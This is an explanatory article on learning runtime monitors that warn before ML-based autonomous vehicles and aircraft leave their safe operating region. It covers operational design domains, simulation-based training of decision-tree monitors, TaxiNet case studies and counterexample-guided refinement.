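# Runtime monitors that warn before a machine-learning system leaves its safe operating region

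## What does a monitor have to predict?

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside another system, reads sensor measurements, and raises an alarm when the system breaks a rule or is about to. Engineers have long used monitors on software and machinery, but machine learning makes monitoring harder. Cars, aircraft and robots now rely on neural networks to interpret camera images and to steer. These networks can work well in one kind of weather and badly in another, for reasons nobody can determine by inspecting their internal numbers. A monitor for such a system has to warn while the conditions for safe operation still hold and there is time for something else to take over.

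Suppose a car uses a camera to stay in its lane. A neural network estimates the car's distance from the centreline in each image, and a controller turns that estimate into a steering angle. This works in clear weather, but when the car drives into fog, the lane markings fade, the estimates become wrong, and the car drifts. The network still produces estimates at the usual rate, and each one looks normal.

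*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car and several lane-keeping networks, each of which may perform better or worse depending on the weather, traffic or time of day. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) examines TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. Rain, time of day and skid marks on the ground may affect its estimates.

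The network in such a system is a black box, meaning that an engineer can record its inputs and outputs but has no access to its internal states or training data. Torfah and colleagues did not know which images TaxiNet had been trained on, so they did not know where the gaps in its training data were. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2025) extend the term to the whole controlled system. They assume that its exact workings are unknown and that they can observe its state only at finitely many moments.

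It is much easier to state what the car must do than when the network will fail. A system-level specification is a precise statement of what the whole system must do. For the aircraft, Torfah and colleagues suggest that the offset from the centreline should not exceed 2.5 metres for more than 10 time steps. A simpler rule is enough for the car, which must never be more than 2.5 metres from the centreline. Both rules concern the vehicle rather than the network. A network can misjudge one image badly and do no harm if the steering is corrected over the next few images.

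Whether a run obeys the rule depends on its trace, the time-ordered record of what happened. A simulator can record a full trace, including the true offset, the fog density and the state of the road paint. An observed trace contains only what the car can measure while it drives. The formal literature treats both systems and rules as sets of traces. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), for instance, a system is the set of all its possible executions, and a property is the set of executions that satisfy it. A system is correct if every one of its traces satisfies the property.

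### From checking a rule to predicting a breach

Runtime verification, a field named after a 2001 workshop, is the established way to watch a running system. An engineer writes the rule in a formal language, and a tool translates it into a small machine. The machine receives events from the running system and returns a verdict on the run so far. For the aircraft rule, if the ten steps have to be consecutive, the machine is a counter. It goes up by one at each step with an offset above 2.5 metres, returns to zero when the aircraft comes back within the limit, and reports a violation when it reaches eleven. Because the method checks one run at a time, it needs no model of the system's internals and so suits a black box.

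For the lane keeper in fog, though, the counter needs the true offset, and the only figure on board may be the network's own estimate, which is the number in doubt. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, regard this as a basic difference between perception and the usual objects of runtime verification. In many systems the measured state supplies the ground truth, but a perception system has none to compare with while it runs. The specification used by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues concerns the car's position and its surroundings, while their monitor reads the context, such as the weather. No tool can translate one directly into the other, so they conclude that the connection has to be learned from data.

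Even a monitor that measured the offset perfectly could warn too late. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, points out that a car takes time to stop, so an alarm at the moment of violation often comes too late to prevent anything. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about a perception module that processes ten images a second. If the module loses an object at time t and the monitor detects this only at t + Δ, the car keeps moving in the meantime, and if Δ is too long, even full braking will not avoid the collision.

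As a rough example, consider a car travelling at 72 km/h, which covers 2 metres between images. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a wet road, it needs 40 metres and 4 seconds to stop, or 40 images. A monitor that also needs three images to produce a result must therefore predict at least 43 steps ahead for the car to stop before the violation would have happened.

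A monitor's prediction horizon, written d, is the number of steps ahead that it predicts. Torfah and colleagues note that engineers usually choose d based on how much time a contingency plan needs. This plan, or fallback, is the safer behaviour that takes over after an alarm, such as braking, handing control to a human driver, or switching to a simpler controller that performs less well but has been verified as safe. A slower fallback needs a longer horizon, which makes prediction harder.

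### The conditions as a written list

The car in the fog is about to leave what industry calls its operational design domain (ODD). In the usual sense, an ODD is a written list of conditions. SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one of its features, was "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO (2023) has since set requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy that manufacturers can use to write such lists. The taxonomy serves mainly levels 3 and 4, where the vehicle drives itself within limits, rather than level 5, where the ODD is unlimited.

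Aviation adopted the idea from the car industry. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition, which refers to the conditions "under which a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as intended". The wording is close to SAE's, but EASA applies it to a machine-learning part of a larger system rather than to the driving system.

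A list for the lane keeper might allow motorways, daylight, visibility above 200 metres and speeds up to 100 km/h. It should also include the sensors' limits. For example, if a camera works poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, the ODD should describe the lighting, according to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*. For each item that a sensor measures, the monitor only has to compare the reading with a limit.

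The operational design domain (ODD) records the conditions the designers intended, which may not match the conditions in which the system is safe. Dario and colleagues complain that the term has no settled meaning and can refer to anything from the conditions one would ideally expect to those engineers can actually specify. They add that teams often turn to machine learning because no one could write the full specification. Cheng and colleagues observe that for complex autonomous systems the ODD often exists only implicitly, in whatever data the developers collected. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain*, criticizes ambiguous terms in the earlier definitions and proposes formal ones.

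Better wording would reduce the ambiguity, but the car could still fail under the listed conditions. Fog with a visibility of 250 metres satisfies the example above, yet the network may lose the markings where the paint has worn thin. The car may also stay safe outside the listed conditions, for example in thicker fog on an empty, freshly painted road. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that performance may drop outside the ODD without any safety issue, and that monitors of the listed conditions may overlook network failures that occur within them.

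### The conditions as behaviour

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) instead defines the ODD by safety, as the conditions under which using the machine-learning components does not endanger the system. The monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave the ODD. Because this definition depends on the system's behaviour, the visibility limit is wherever the system begins to fail, and nobody has to guess it in advance.

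Cluitmans, whose supervisor Sebastian Junges is a co-author of the 2021 tutorial on TaxiNet, restates the formal definition. An ODD is a triple (O, obs, d). O is the observable alphabet, the set of readings that the monitor can receive in one step. The observation map obs turns a full trace into an observed one by discarding the rest, and d is the prediction horizon. Let R be the set of all runs that the system can produce, counting unfinished runs as well, and let φ be the specification. With one correction, which comes up below, the definition then reads:

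> An observed trace σ is inside the ODD if every run ττ′ in R satisfies φ, where τ is a run in R with obs(τ) = σ and τ′ is a continuation of d steps.

The observed trace is inside if none of the situations the car could be in, given what its sensors have shown, can lead to a violation within the next d steps. An exit is a change from inside to outside.

Choosing obs takes judgement. Cluitmans leaves out the cars' absolute positions, which the simulator provides but a real car could not rely on, and cites the state of the headlights as a reading with little bearing on collisions. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues would give the monitor the weather and the time of day, but suggest that it might be better to withhold the camera images and the network's output, because the monitor is there to check whether those can be trusted. The specification has to apply to full runs. Cluitmans writes φ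 as a set of observable traces, which would not work for a car that cannot measure its own offset. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues define their specification over all variables of the vehicle and its environment, as the definition requires.

A monitor cannot store an endless history, so it reads an observation window, the last l steps of the observed trace. Formally, the monitor is a function f that maps each window of length l to either alarm or no alarm. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the use of a window with skid marks. A small patch may disturb TaxiNet for a moment before the aircraft recovers, but a long stretch could take the aircraft off the runway. To tell these apart, the monitor needs more than the current reading, but it does not need to include a patch that the aircraft crossed a minute ago. Henzinger and colleagues likewise leave the number of past states read and the number of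 future states predicted as parameters. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues let their monitor read only the current context, which amounts to l = 1, and remark that a bounded history reduces to this case. One can pack the last l readings into a single large one.

A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a violation. In Cluitmans's notation, a perfect monitor returns 1 exactly when the trace is inside the ODD, but his "false positive" is an alarm that is not followed by a violation. A reader who takes 1 to mean "positive" will therefore swap the two kinds of error, which have very different consequences. Always using "positive" to mean an alarm avoids this confusion.

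| | A violation would follow within d steps | No violation would follow within d steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | correct alarm (true positive) | false alarm (false positive) |
| **No alarm** | missed exit (false negative) | correct silence (true negative) |

"Would follow" means would follow if the machine-learning component stayed in control. When an alarm leads to braking, that run never happens, so nobody can check afterwards whether the alarm was needed. Cluitmans, who could not check for false alarms in his simulation, uses two cruder figures, the share of runs with an alarm and the share of runs with a violation. The second figure also covers alarms that come too late. If a monitor raises its alarm the full d steps ahead and the car still crashes despite braking as hard as it can, the table counts the alarm as correct.

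### Four runs in the fog

In a toy version of the lane keeper, the monitor receives one reading per step, "clear" or "fog", and the system can produce only four runs of four steps each. As before, the specification allows a distance of at most 2.5 metres from the centreline.

| Run | Observed trace | Lane paint (not observed) | True offset in metres (not observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clear, clear, clear, clear | worn | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 |
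| B | clear, fog, fog, fog | fresh | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 |
| C | clear, fog, fog, fog | worn | 0.2, 0.6, 1.7, **2.9** |
| D | clear, fog, clear, clear | worn | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 |

With a horizon of d = 2, if the monitor has received "clear, clear" after two steps, the car can only be in run A, whose next two offsets are harmless, so the trace is inside the ODD. If it has received "clear, fog", the car may be in run B, C or D. Run C reaches an offset of 2.9 metres two steps later, which alone is enough to put the trace outside the ODD, so a perfect monitor raises an alarm.

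The alarm is correct in run C but false in runs B and D, even though the monitor has classified the trace correctly under the definition. This happens because membership in the ODD depends on the worst run that fits the observations, and the run that actually takes place may be safe. Even a monitor that reproduces the ODD perfectly can therefore raise false alarms, so a count of false alarms alone does not show that the monitor is badly built.

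If the horizon is shortened to d = 1, the trace "clear, fog" is now inside, because the next offsets are 0.9, 1.7 and 0.5 metres, all within the limit. One step later, "clear, fog, clear" is inside and "clear, fog, fog" is outside. Run D no longer gets a false alarm, and run C gets its warning one step before the violation instead of two. Run B still gets a false alarm because the monitor receives the same readings as in run C.

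The window length l also matters. With d = 1 and l = 1, the monitor receives "fog" after both step two and step three, but it should raise an alarm only after step three. No function of that input can be correct both times. With l = 2, it receives "clear, fog" and then "fog, fog", so it can distinguish the two cases.

### Where the definition needs care

The correction mentioned earlier concerns the continuations. In the formula Cluitmans prints, τ′ ranges over all sequences of d steps, including sequences that no car could drive. In one of these, the car is in the middle of a clear, dry road and a tenth of a second later is three metres to the side, which violates φ. Taken literally, the formula therefore puts every trace the system produces outside the ODD, and a monitor that implemented it would always raise an alarm.

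He is very unlikely to mean this, because his explanation of the formula calls the extended trace an "execution" and he trains his monitors on simulated runs. Torfah and colleagues evaluate the future "along the original simulation run", so they consider only what the system did next. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues likewise call a system correct when all of its own traces satisfy the specification. Without the condition that ττ′ must itself be a run of the system, the definition would not work.

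It also depends on the set R of possible runs, which is unknown for a black box. In practice, an approximation replaces R, usually a collection of simulated runs. Such approximations are standard in runtime verification, as *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* records. Each additional run is another chance to find a violation, so adding runs to R can only shrink the ODD, and leaving runs out can only enlarge it. A model that includes impossible behaviour therefore leads to needless alarms, while a set of simulations that omits run C leads to a missed exit, because without run C the trace "clear, fog" is inside the ODD at either horizon.

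The words "for every run" are also very strict. Suppose that a thousand different runs begin with "clear, fog" and only one of them ends in a violation. The trace "clear, fog" is then outside, and if all thousand runs occur equally often, a perfect monitor raises 999 false alarms for each correct one. On an open road, with a horizon of several seconds, probably few traces would be inside, if any, because the runs include the behaviour of everyone else on the road and there is nearly always some continuation in which another driver swerves.

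One remedy is to consider how likely a violation is. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues judge a controller by the probability that the system violates its specification, given the current context. They set no prediction horizon and leave the predictive version for future work. One could similarly call a trace outside only if the probability of a violation within d steps exceeds some small threshold. This seems to be what most people would want from a warning in a car. But a probability needs a distribution over runs, and in a simulation the engineer chooses how often fog coincides with worn paint. If they coincide more often on real roads, the computed risk is too low. The strict definition gives the same answer whatever the frequencies are, as long as R contains the right runs. It is still the clearer statement of what "safe" should mean, but a monitor that people would leave switched on probably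 needs the probabilistic definition.

The last difficulty is that a trace counts as inside the ODD if no run begins with it. In the toy example, no run begins with "fog, fog", so a statement about every run that does is vacuously true, meaning that there is no run that could make it false. This is harmless if the system really cannot produce the trace, because the monitor will never receive it. But when simulated runs replace R, a trace may be missing only because nobody simulated it. If a developer simulates no snow, every snowy trace counts as inside the ODD, and those are among the traces for which one would most want an alarm.

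A related problem occurs at the end of a recording. If a simulation stops at the moment of a collision, a trace from just before the collision has no continuation of d full steps, so it also counts as inside under the definition. Counting continuations of up to d steps, as Torfah and colleagues do when they label their data, avoids this problem.

One way to handle unfamiliar traces is to require that at least one known run match the observations, so that anything never simulated counts as outside the safe operating region. The monitor then raises an alarm at every new combination of readings, dangerous or not, and it meets more of these combinations as it takes in more readings. Many designers prefer to leave unfamiliar inputs to a separate novelty detector, which flags out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning those unlike the network's training data.

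## How is a monitor learned from simulated runs?

Nobody can list every run a black-box system might produce, but a simulator can generate thousands, including some that end off the road. Torfah and colleagues use these runs as training examples. They pair each stretch of readings with a record of what happened next, and a standard learning algorithm searches for a rule that separates the readings that preceded a violation from the rest. They generate the runs with two open-source tools: Scenic, a language for describing environments, and VerifAI, a toolkit that samples environments, runs the simulations and checks the results. The situations the engineer simulates and the readings the monitor may use affect what it warns about at least as much as the learning algorithm does.

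### Generating and scoring the runs

A Scenic program describes a distribution of environments, and each sample from it is one scene. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) wrote such a program for TaxiNet in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. The time of day is uniform between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the scenes are dry, with any of six cloud types. The rest have rain at 25% to 100% intensity and one of the three cloud types that go with rain. The aircraft starts in the first 2,000 metres of the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, and points up to 30 degrees away from straight ahead.

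These quantities are semantic features, meaning properties of the scene that a person would recognise. Six of them describe a whole scene, so the space to search is much smaller than the space of camera images. Failures found in this space also occur under conditions that could arise at an airport, such as a clear sky at three in the afternoon. Searches over pixels tend to find tiny patterns of noise that fool the network but that a camera is unlikely to record.

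VerifAI sends each scene to a simulator, here the flight simulator X-Plane. X-Plane renders the camera image, TaxiNet estimates the offset, the controller steers, and the aircraft moves. X-Plane then renders the next image from the new position. The whole loop has to run because the specification concerns the aircraft, not the network.

The toolkit then scores the run. Engineers can write the specification in Metric Temporal Logic, a formal language for rules with time limits, and VerifAI computes a number called the robustness, ρ, which measures how far the run was from breaking the rule. For the rule "always stay within 2.5 metres", the robustness is the smallest margin at any time t:

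> ρ = min over t of (2.5 − |offset at t|)

The four runs of the toy lane keeper in the previous section score 2.2 (A), 1.4 (B), −0.4 (C) and 1.8 (D). A pass/fail verdict would be the same for A, B and D. The scores also show that B came closest of the three to failing, which helps guide a search algorithm.

VerifAI can spread its samples evenly over the feature space or use earlier scores to concentrate on failures. Fremont and colleagues tried cross-entropy sampling, which does the latter by repeatedly shifting the distribution towards the scenes with the worst scores. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler gave roughly 79% probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway. Another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres and interrupts the painted lines.

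Such a search gives the learner more violations to learn from, and Torfah and colleagues suggest adding extra failures to the training data even if they rarely occur. The drawback is that violations become more common in the data than in the original program or at a real airport. The program also never produces night scenes, so a monitor trained on its runs is not trained for night conditions.

Since these studies, Scenic 3.0 (2023) has added three-dimensional environments, and *ScenicProver* (2025) has introduced a framework for the probabilistic verification of systems with learned components.

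### From runs to labelled windows

A simulator records far more than a vehicle can measure, so the raw runs cannot be used directly as training data. Torfah and colleagues convert them in stages they call mapping, segmentation and disambiguation.

Mapping applies the observation map obs to the simulated runs. Its simplest form is a projection, which drops some readings at each step, such as the lane paint and the true offset in the toy lane keeper. A projection can drop a reading only in certain situations or always. In their tutorial slides, Torfah and colleagues give the examples of dropping the camera when it rains and never including the temperature.

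Mapping can also use filters, which retain information from earlier readings. A filter might smooth a GPS position or add up recent deviations. Torfah and colleagues suggest a filter that tracks how the taxiing aircraft's heading has been changing. Such a filter lets a monitor with a short window use some information from before the window began. The filter relies on a model of how the readings relate to the state of the system. The model need not be exact, but a better model gives a better monitor.

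Segmentation cuts each observed trace into windows of l steps and labels each window. The windows slide along the run, so they can begin at any point. If every example began at the start of a simulation, the monitor could depend on the starting situation or on events that no longer matter. The first few steps have too few earlier readings to fill a window. Cluitmans, who uses windows of five readings, repeats the first reading to fill the gap.

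The label records whether the specification held during the steps after the window, up to the prediction horizon, in the same simulated run. Small differences in the labelling rule matter. Cluitmans checks for a collision exactly d steps after the window. He uses a simple simulator built into Scenic in which colliding cars pass through each other, so two cars could overlap at one moment and be clear of each other d steps later. Some windows recorded during a collision were therefore labelled "safe". He fixed this by making the moving car stop immediately on contact. Checking every step up to the horizon would also have labelled most of these windows correctly.

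With l = 2 and d = 1, the toy runs produce eight labelled windows, two from each run:

| Window | Runs it comes from | What happened one step later |
|---|---|---|
| clear, clear | A (twice) | safe both times |
| clear, fog | B, C, D | safe all three times |
| fog, clear | D | safe |
| fog, fog | B, C | safe in B, violation in C |

The last row is contradictory because the same window has two labels. Disambiguation resolves this before learning starts. A conservative rule labels the window as a violation if any copy of it led to a violation. A quantitative rule can instead average the robustness of the copies.

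The two rules give different labels in this example. One step after "fog, fog", the margin is 1.4 metres in run B and −0.4 metres in run C. The average is 0.5 metres, so the quantitative rule labels the window "safe" and the monitor misses the only violation in the data. Runs like C would have to make up about 78% of the cases before the average fell below zero. Because the average depends on how often each run occurs, the choice of sampling method affects the labels. The conservative rule matches the strict definition of the ODD, but a single odd run, perhaps caused by a simulator glitch, is enough to make it label a window unsafe permanently.

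Exact duplicates are common only when the readings are coarse. If a sensor reports distance to the millimetre, hardly any two windows will be identical. The learning algorithm then has to handle contradictions between nearly identical windows with different labels.

### Exact and approximate learning

An exact learner searches for the simplest rule that agrees with every label in the training data. The result could be a small machine like the counter in the previous section, except that an algorithm builds it from examples. If the data covered every possible window, the monitor would classify every window correctly.

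Torfah and colleagues say this does not suit their problem, partly because noise from rounding and random behaviour in the simulator produces contradictory labels, which many efficient exact algorithms cannot handle. Resolving the contradictions conservatively makes the monitor raise too many alarms.

The other reason is the size of the alphabet, the set of different readings that the monitor can receive in one step. Even a coarse encoding of the taxiing problem has 16 times of day (with the night counted as one), 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 intervals for the starting position, and a yes-or-no flag for skid marks:

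> 16 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 6,144

A useful monitor would probably need finer divisions than these, and using windows of ten steps further multiplies the number of possible inputs. If only the skid-mark flag can change during a run, the other four features have 3,072 combinations and the flag has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns over ten steps, which gives more than three million possible windows. Five hundred simulations can cover at most 500 of the 3,072 fixed combinations, or about 16%. Finding the smallest exact rule for data collected in advance is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

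An approximate learner allows some mistakes and minimises a measure of them, such as the share of windows it misclassifies. Many of these methods have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that, given enough training data, the monitor will with high probability correctly classify most traces it receives. How much data is enough and what happens when the real world differs from the simulator are separate problems.

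The measure can also weight one kind of error more heavily than the other. When Torfah and colleagues adjusted these weights for TaxiNet, the monitors raised more false alarms but missed fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway.

### Why decision trees

VerifAI can train automata, neural networks and decision trees as monitors. Torfah and colleagues chose decision trees for TaxiNet, and Cluitmans chose them for his simulated cars. A decision tree is a series of questions about single readings, such as whether the time is after noon. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

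Many learning algorithms build the tree from the top down and at each point choose the question that best separates the labels. Cluitmans measures how well a question separates them with the Gini impurity, the probability that two randomly chosen windows have different labels. If a share p of the windows led to a violation, the impurity is 2p(1 − p).

Suppose 20 of 100 windows led to a violation, which gives an impurity of 0.32. The question "Is it a clear afternoon?" separates 25 windows, 18 of which led to a violation, from the other 75, only 2 of which did. The impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes, is about 0.14. If no other question gives a lower figure, the algorithm puts this one at the top of the tree and repeats the process within each group.

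Decision trees are attractive mainly because people can read them. The monitor checks a component that nobody can inspect, so an equally opaque monitor would help little. Torfah and colleagues argue that a monitor with only statistical support has to be more trustworthy than the system it watches, and that engineers should be able to examine it by hand or with verification tools. Trees are also quick to train, and Cluitmans notes that they assume nothing about how the data is distributed. Engineers can limit their depth to keep them small enough to run on board.

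However, each question in a decision tree tests only one reading, while danger often depends on a combination. For example, whether a car 20 metres from an obstacle is in danger depends on its speed, and a tree can only approximate that relationship with a series of separate thresholds. Cluitmans's tree for his hardest scenario grew to 415 nodes, which is readable in principle but too large to fit legibly in his thesis.

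A neural network can represent such combinations directly, but it may need more data. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues compared neural-network monitors with logistic regression, a much simpler model that converts a weighted sum of readings into a probability. With the same amount of data, the logistic regression monitors usually performed better. The researchers did not test trees, but this result suggests a tree may be a reasonable choice even where a more flexible model could in theory do better.

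### Who chooses the simulations

The methods described so far use passive learning, in which all the data is collected before learning begins. This is easier than active learning, in which the learner chooses further simulations as it learns, focusing on cases where its predictions are least certain.

The learner queries a window of observations, but the simulator accepts only a starting scene. To learn what follows ten steps of skid marks after a clear stretch, someone has to find a scene that produces that sequence. Torfah and colleagues mention the crude solution of running simulations until the sequence turns up and storing the others for later, which is rarely practical. The problem mostly disappears if the monitor reads only features that stay fixed during a run, such as the weather, because the engineer can set them directly. Torfah and colleagues also warn that active learners often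 ignore how likely a situation is, which can make it harder to build monitors for rare events, and that the statistical guarantees are weaker.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues have since tested whether choosing which scenes to simulate produces a better monitor. Their monitor reads the context and selects one of several driving controllers, or a safe fallback if it predicts that none of them is safe to use. Scenic can set most of the context at the start of a simulation, so the learner can draw many candidate scenes and simulate the one whose outcome is most uncertain to it. The researchers trained two neural networks of the same design on equal amounts of data, one with scenes chosen in this way and one with random scenes, and ran 500 simulations with each.

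For plain lane keeping, the actively trained network and the one trained on random scenes performed almost identically. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suggest that the random data already contained enough informative cases. In a harder scenario with pedestrians and other vehicles, the actively trained network was much less likely to switch to the fallback unnecessarily. The network trained on random scenes completed more runs safely at some settings, but largely because it switched to the fallback so readily. Active learning therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the situations that matter are hard to find by chance, though the experiment covers only two simulated scenarios.

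### The taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet was a good candidate for a monitor because better training had not made it safe. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many simulations started further out, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within that distance and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway 9.1% of the time.

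The researchers traced one cause of the network's poor performance to the aircraft's own shadow. The network performed badly on clear afternoons, despite the good light, because the shadow moved across the images. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, and every run met the specification, so the fault lay in the network and not in the steering. Retraining raised the success rate to 86% at best, and they wrote that the remaining 14% was clearly too much for a safety-critical system.

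The monitoring experiment of 2021 used the same Scenic program and a looser limit of 2.5 metres. In symbols, where ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "from then on", the specification was:

> φ = ◇[0, 10 s] □ (|offset| < 2.5 m)

Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and labelled the data at every time step. For each label, they skipped the 5 steps of the prediction horizon and checked the next 10. The label was "safe" if φ held in at least 8 of those 10 steps, a threshold meant to ignore brief violations from which the aircraft recovers. For example, a window ending at step 100 got its label from steps 106 to 115. The general recipe instead checks the steps up to the horizon.

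It is unclear whether φ at a given step covers the rest of the run or only that step, and the two readings would produce quite different training data. Taken literally, φ requires the aircraft to remain near the centreline until the end of the run. If the aircraft finished far off course, φ would then be false at every earlier step, and every window in that run would count as dangerous. The stated aim of ignoring brief violations fits better with checking the offset at each step.

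From these runs, Torfah and colleagues learned decision trees with two observation maps. One map kept only what was fixed at the start: the weather, the time of day, and the aircraft's initial position and heading. Because these values could not change during a run, its windows were one step long. The monitor raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather. Afternoon alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud, when the aircraft casts no visible shadow. The tree's inputs did not include shadows, but its alarms were concentrated in the conditions where shadows appear, which is consistent with the cause that Fremont and colleagues had already confirmed by switching the shadows off.

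With this monitor, the aircraft still ran off the runway in many simulations, usually near the markers 1,000 feet (about 305 metres) from the runway's start. A long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centreline there, and TaxiNet's estimates became inaccurate. The monitor could not determine from the weather and starting position when the aircraft had reached the marks.

The other map added information about skid marks and used windows of 10 steps. The new monitor raised an alarm after the aircraft had driven over skid marks for 10 steps. A simple stand-in for a human pilot then took over and steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet regained control once the aircraft had left the marks. The learning method was the same, and the improvement came from what the monitor could observe.

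In an earlier study, Fremont and colleagues placed an artificial skid mark on the runway in their first simulations, then removed it because its effect was negligible. The two results are compatible if the aircraft recovers from a single mark but not from a long stretch of them. The earlier study also found that one retrained version of TaxiNet had trouble in the first 400 metres of the runway, which include the 1,000-foot markers, but it did not link this to skid marks.

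It is less certain that the monitor learned to recognise skid marks in general. The tutorial slides give the added input as the aircraft's current position and do not mention skid marks. On a single runway, position and marks are hard to tell apart because the marks are always in the same place. A monitor that had learned the position would still raise an alarm there after a crew removed the marks, and it would miss similar marks at another airport. Even if the input was the marks themselves, a real aircraft would need a way to detect them. The obvious sensor is a camera, but Torfah and colleagues would rather keep camera images out of the monitor.

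The evidence for both monitors is qualitative. Torfah and colleagues describe when the alarms occurred and show a few example runs in which the aircraft stays closer to the centreline with a monitor than without one. They give no rates of false alarms or missed exits for either monitor, so we can't tell how many dangerous runs the skid-mark monitor caught, or how often it took control from a network that was doing well. Those figures would have been fairly easy to obtain, since the simulator can run new scenes and record what happens without intervention.

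## How is a monitor improved by its own mistakes?

Running new scenes in the simulator shows how often a monitor errs and on which windows. These windows make good training examples because they tend to come from situations that the first batch of data covered badly. Torfah and Seshia use them in a method called counterexample-guided refinement, which they evaluated on an autonomous driving case study. In Cluitmans's account of the method, a counterexample is any window on which the monitor errs, whether by raising a false alarm or by missing an exit.

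### The refinement loop

The loop has five steps:

1. Simulate a first batch of runs and turn them into labelled windows.
2. Train a candidate monitor on all the windows collected so far.
3. Simulate fresh runs, and record the candidate's verdict on each window and what happened afterwards.
4. Apply the conformance test. If the candidate's error rates on the fresh runs are low enough, stop and keep it.
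5. Otherwise, add the false alarms and missed exits to the data with their correct labels, and return to step 2.

The toy lane keeper from the earlier sections shows what this can and cannot fix. Suppose the window is two readings, the horizon is one step, and the first batch contains runs A, B and D but not C. No window in the data precedes a violation, so the first candidate never raises an alarm. The fresh runs then include run C. The candidate raises no alarm at "fog, fog", and one step later the car is 2.9 metres from the centreline. After this missed exit is added to the data, the next candidate raises an alarm at "fog, fog" under the conservative labelling rule.

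In the next round, run B produces a false alarm at the same window. Adding it to the data changes nothing, because the conservative rule keeps the label. The loop has filled a gap in the simulations, but more rounds will never separate B from C, because their readings are identical.

The conformance test in step 4 checks how well the monitor's verdicts agree with the outcomes. It needs fresh runs because a monitor usually does well on its own training data. The runs should also come from the original distribution of scenes. A sampler that concentrates on failures is good for finding counterexamples, but the error rate on its scenes does not show how often the monitor errs in ordinary driving. A later section covers how many runs the test needs.

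Repeating the test makes it less reliable. Suppose a bad monitor has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the loop runs for 50 rounds without producing a better one. The chance that at least one of the 50 candidates passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A sensible precaution is to set aside one more batch of runs and test on it only once, after the loop has stopped.

Simulation time is the main constraint. Once a monitor is fairly good, it classifies most new runs correctly, and those runs produce no counterexamples. *EvoEye* (2026), which describes a monitor for automated driving systems, treats choosing new runs as a search, within a fixed amount of simulation time, for scenarios that expose the current monitor's weaknesses. It also notes that new data helps only if the monitor can represent what the data contains. A fixed set of rules, for example, will not improve much however many runs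 an engineer collects.

### Three scenarios with a parked car

Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis follows the loop round by round. In each of its three scenarios, a car drives near a parked car and must not crash, which is the whole specification. A plain lane-following algorithm drives the car, not a neural network. The monitor reads the distances from the car's front left and front right corners to the parked car, how fast each distance is changing, and the steering angle. Its window is 5 steps, its horizon is 10 steps (1 second), and the fallback is to brake.

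The scenarios differ in difficulty. In the first, the parked car is directly ahead, slightly to the left or right, and the two cars collide if and only if they are in the same lane. The monitor also receives a reading of whether they share a lane. The second places both cars at random on lane centrelines and removes that reading. In the third, the moving car starts behind the parked one at the side of the road and has to steer around it.

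Cluitmans ran 50 rounds for each scenario, with 2,000 new runs per round. He retrained the tree from scratch every time, because new data changes the mix of labels that determines the best questions. At the end, he compared the system without a monitor and with the final one:

| Scenario | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, final monitor | Runs with an alarm, final monitor |
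|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane reading available | 27.40% | 0.00% | 27.40% |
| 2. Random placement | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
| 3. Leaving a parking space | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

The first scenario tested whether the method works at all. The tree needed only one question, whether the cars were in the same lane, and no collision occurred in any round.

In the second, the collision rate fell suddenly to almost zero after about 20 rounds. The tree had grown by about 70 nodes in round 19, which Cluitmans thinks probably explains the fall. The share of runs with an alarm stayed roughly level, so the later monitors prevented more collisions without stopping the car more often.

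The third scenario went wrong in a different way. Collisions became rarer, but the alarm rate climbed to nearly 100% in some later rounds. Cluitmans remarks that the monitor was arguably better near the start, when both rates were fairly low. An engineer who runs the loop for a fixed number of rounds should keep every candidate and choose among them afterwards, since the last one may not be the best.

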